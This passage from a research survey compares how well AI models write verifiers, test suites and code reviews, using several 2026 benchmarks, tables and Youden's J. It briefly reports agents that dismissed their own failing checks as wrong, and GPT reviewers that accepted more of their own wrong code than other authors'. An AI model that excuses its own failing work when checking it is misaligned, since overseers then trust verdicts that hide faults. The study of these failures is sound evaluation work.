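Strengthening a verifier usually requires a reference solution or a person with time to write tests. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature often has neither. A model could instead write an executable check, or read the finished work and judge it directly.

### Writing a check before any attempt exists

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to write verifiers for agent tasks. A coding agent receives the task and its starting files, and writes a program that will later pass or fail other agents' attempts. It doesn't see a reference solution, the official tests or any attempt. Veritas adds three things to an ordinary agent harness:

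- A list of the evidence the verifier will receive, such as the final files, with an instruction to check nothing else. If the final state contradicts what an agent said it did, the state decides.
- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law, finance and airline service, for requirements that the task leaves unstated. Veritas uses it only when the verifier can read the attempt's log.
- Nine principles for writing checks. For example, a check should test the outcome rather than the method, and be as loose as possible while still rejecting wrong work.

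The harness then runs the new verifier on a simple wrong attempt, such as the untouched starting files. If the verifier crashes or accepts the attempt, the agent can rewrite the verifier once.

The table shows results on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, all with the model GLM-5.2. Veritas itself runs on OpenCode, an open-source agent harness.

| Set-up | Reference solutions accepted | No-op attempts rejected | Damaged results rejected |
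|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode alone | 36% | 94% | 89% |
| Veritas | 45% | 97% | 89% |
| Claude Code alone | 42% | 82% | 79% |
| Claude Code with Veritas's additions | 52% | 100% | 94% |

Veritas rejected the no-op attempt on 32 of the 33 tasks but accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions. The table counts a missing verdict as an error, but Veritas failed to give a verdict on only 7 of 189 attempts, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 11 of the other 18 reference solutions. In a similar case with two other models, the verifiers rejected the reference solution because they required an exact answer that the models had guessed.

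Giving the agent more information can make its verifiers stricter without making them better. On τ²-bench, removing the nine principles but keeping the other additions lowered agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenCode alone scored 0.56. Without the principles, the agent wrote more assertions and rejected more correct work.

Veritas agreed with the official verdicts more closely than seven other harnesses on all four benchmarks that run code. But its lead over the best of them was only 0.03 to 0.08, and two runs of the same set-up can differ by that much. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's Codex CLI did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

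### Checks that demand too much

Like many of the tests in OpenAI's audits, a model-written check can require something the specification doesn't.

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents write faithful checks. Each of the 291 tasks gives an agent one requirement from a real Python project, along with a correct implementation. The agent writes checks and the inputs to run them on. The researchers then run the checks on a version that breaks the requirement, on the correct implementation, and on at least one other version that still meets the requirement. Checks are faithful if they reject the broken version and accept all the others.

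| Agent | Violation caught | Valid version rejected | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

The researchers kept only violations that the project's existing tests missed, so an ordinary bug would probably be easier to catch. The rejections of valid versions are harder to excuse, because the agents could read both the requirement and a correct implementation.

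The agents seem to have copied their checks from the code they saw. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers showed them the faulty version instead of the correct implementation, without saying it was faulty. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and the share of tasks where the agents' checks rejected the correct implementation rose from 0–15% to 12–41%.

Agents also reacted differently when their own checks rejected the code they were testing. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually decided the checks were wrong, and Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek usually decided the code was wrong, which kept their detection rates up. An agent that tests its own unfinished work also has to decide whether the code or the check is wrong.

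### Verifiers that reject everything

In *VerifierBench*, nineteen models wrote verifiers for 222 tasks with no implementation to copy. The researchers ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts, including correct solutions in unusual forms and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong attempts but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. They accepted an average of 79% of correct attempts when checking a tool call and 40% when checking a code change.

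Most of these false fails, 88% to 96% in the records of nine models, came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task. Such a verifier correctly rejects all wrong work, so a developer who tested it only on wrong attempts would think it excellent.

In one bank-card task, for example, the agent wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's disputes. All nine correct attempts used that query, so the verifier rejected them. The agent's own trial solution didn't use the query, but it never passed either, because the agent had used up its allowance for running code.

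The researchers read 16 faulty verifiers closely. In eight cases, the agent had never seen its verifier accept a complete solution. In the other eight, the agent had seen this, but had tried only the kind of solution its verifier allowed. One Django verifier wrongly prohibited changes to files named `__init__.py`, and the agent's trial solutions all changed other files, so more trials of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. The researchers chose the 16 cases for their failures, so the cases show how the errors survive but not how common each kind is.

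### Test suites for whole programs

Models also write tests that miss many faults in larger programs. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. They then ran each suite on altered copies of its application, an average of 74 per application, each of which broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best suites, which caught 55.5% of the altered copies. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and the other four agents' caught less than 40%.

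The same agents were much better at building the applications than at testing them. Programs that Opus 5 wrote from the specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. Agents' test suites didn't improve when they were also given the working application, so the problem was probably not an unclear specification. In one case, a command had to accept several file paths and the altered copy ignored the second, but GPT-5.6's test used only one path. GPT-5.6's suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites.

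The 55.5% is not an estimate of how many real bugs a suite would catch, because the researchers made each fault very narrow. For 73% of the faults, only one reference test fails.

Although 96% of Opus 5's individual tests passed on the correct application, a suite of 600 tests at that rate would contain about 24 that fail on it. A developer who required every test to pass would therefore reject a correct program. Egashira and colleagues removed the failing tests before counting the faults caught, but doing so requires a correct program, which a user with a new request doesn't have.

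Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, tried model-written tests on 82,579 patches that agents had produced for 619 real issues. GPT-5.6's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Opus 5's were better balanced, rejecting 85.9% and accepting 66.8%. Each agent's tests reproduced the issue and judged every patch correctly on at most 9.2% of the tasks. That standard is severe with an average of 133 patches per task, and the researchers had also removed the easiest tasks.

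Some of the disagreements are also debatable, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests. For a bug in the web server Caddy, GPT-5.6's test differed from the official test on two points that the issue doesn't mention. It ignored the order of some network addresses, which the official test checks, and it required an error when a setting was empty, which the official test doesn't require.

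### When AI-written tests make repairs worse

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) measured how such tests affect an agent that relies on them. One agent writes a test from the issue and the buggy code, without seeing any patch. The harness checks that the test fails on the buggy code, then locks the test. A second agent writes a patch and, if the patch fails the test, can revise it up to five times. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified when Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, writes the patches.

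| Who wrote the test | Tests that fail before the reference fix and pass after it | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The project's developers | – | 69.4% |

With tests from the untrained Qwen model, the repair agent did 3.9 points worse than with no test. Apart from chance variation between runs, the loss must come from false fails, where a bad test rejected a correct first patch and the agent then broke it. False passes can't have caused the drop, because a first patch that passed the test went straight to the official grader, just as it would have without a test.

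Good tests helped strong models too. GPT-5.6 resolved 81.5% of the issues alone and 85.7% with tests it had written separately. On SWE-bench Pro, where issues tend to involve more separate behaviours, its own tests added only 0.7 points, while the developers' tests added 11.8. These gains required extra computation, which the comparison doesn't adjust for.

The number of tests seems to matter less than their quality. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports that changing how many tests agents write does not significantly change their results. Generated tests also let some incorrect patches pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment with two older models in which 50 of 229 and 58 of 176 patches that passed generated tests failed the withheld evaluation.

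### Models as reviewers

A model can judge code directly instead of writing a test for someone else to run. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review code that the same ten models had written in BOBA-Bench runs. Each model supplied 109 pairs of implementations, one wrong and one correct, of the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run tests.

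The study measures reviewers by Youden's J:

J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 wrong programs and 100 correct ones. If it rejects 70 of the wrong ones and accepts 90 of the correct ones, J is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer that rejects 60 programs from each group also scores 0, even though it catches most of the wrong ones. J equals *t* − *f*, the difference that determined whether training with a noisy verifier made a model better or worse.

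| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Opus 5.5 had the highest J.

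To tell a pair apart, a reviewer must reject the wrong version and accept the correct one. If GPT-6 Astra had accepted and rejected versions at random, at the rates in the table, it would have told about 25% of the pairs apart. It told 8.6% apart because it usually gave both versions the same verdict. Its verdict apparently depended more on the request, or on something else the two versions shared, than on whether the code worked.

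Reviews this weak only slightly reduce the share of accepted work that is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 submissions are correct. At Opus 5.5's rates, the reviewer accepts 74 correct submissions and 15 wrong ones, so the wrong share falls from 20% of all submissions to 17% of accepted ones. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, it accepts 33 correct and 8 wrong, which leaves the wrong share at 19.5%, and it sends back more than half of the correct work for revision.

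The reviewers did poorly even when they ran the code. Their own tests ran in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes no rate by more than two points. But their task was hard. An agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, so the sample excludes mistakes that the agent found and fixed. Reviewers would probably do better on rougher code.

### Reviewers with more to go on

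Some model judges do much better. In an experiment in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, for competition programming problems. Given the problem statement and a few worked test cases, it accepted 310 of 336 good specifications and rejected 142 of 191 bad ones, even though the same model had written them all.

The next table compares J across several studies. I​t can't rank the methods, because each study used different work and different mistakes.

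| Who judged, and how | Wrong work rejected | Correct work accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, judging specifications (*Verus-SpecGym*) | 74% | 92% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing verifiers (*VerifierBench*) | 95% | 67% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, writing tests (Lu and colleagues) | 86% | 67% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6, writing tests (Lu and colleagues) | 89% | 50% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reviewing code (Cuadron and Gupta) | 23% | 92% | 0.15 |

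Concrete evidence seems to help models judge code more than longer deliberation does. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gave models assertions about a program's intermediate values to use when judging it. With these assertions, the correlation between a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts and the truth rose from 0.39 to 0.49. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead lowered the correlation for all three models tested. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate review prompts can make a model criticise correct code more.

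### When a second model adds evidence

If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 wrong patches and their misses are independent, about 9 patches get past both. If they miss the same 30, the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family miss nearly the same patches, because they share training data and blind spots. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself.

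The BOBA-Bench reviews support part of this. The three GPT reviewers each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other authors'. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they seem to favour their own work in general. They were stricter with other authors' code but hardly better at telling correct code from wrong code.

Models from different companies also struggle with the same tasks. If the ten models failed independently, we would expect fewer than one BOBA-Bench chain on which all ten failed the first attempt, but this happened on 16% of the chains. That makes independent errors unlikely, though the models may have made different mistakes on the same chain. Experiments that swap in another company's reviewer also change the reviewer's skill, so they can't show that independence alone caused an improvement, as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026)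 acknowledges.

Hiding the new code from the model that writes the tests removes one source of shared error, since the agents in Zhong and colleagues' study tended to copy whatever implementation they saw. GPT-5.6 gained from tests it wrote separately, which suggests that this can help even when the same model writes both the code and the tests. But Tao and colleagues point out that separate conversations do not make the errors statistically independent, because both agents can misread the issue in the same way. That may be why the test suites Claude Fable 5 wrote from the specification alone in BOBA-Bench caught so little of its own wrong code.

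A misreading that two models share is easier to expose with information that neither produced. If both models believe that every fourth year is a leap year, a second review will probably repeat the error, but a published calendar for 1900 will contradict it because it has no February 29. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the developers' tests provided such outside information and raised the repair rate more than any model's tests did.
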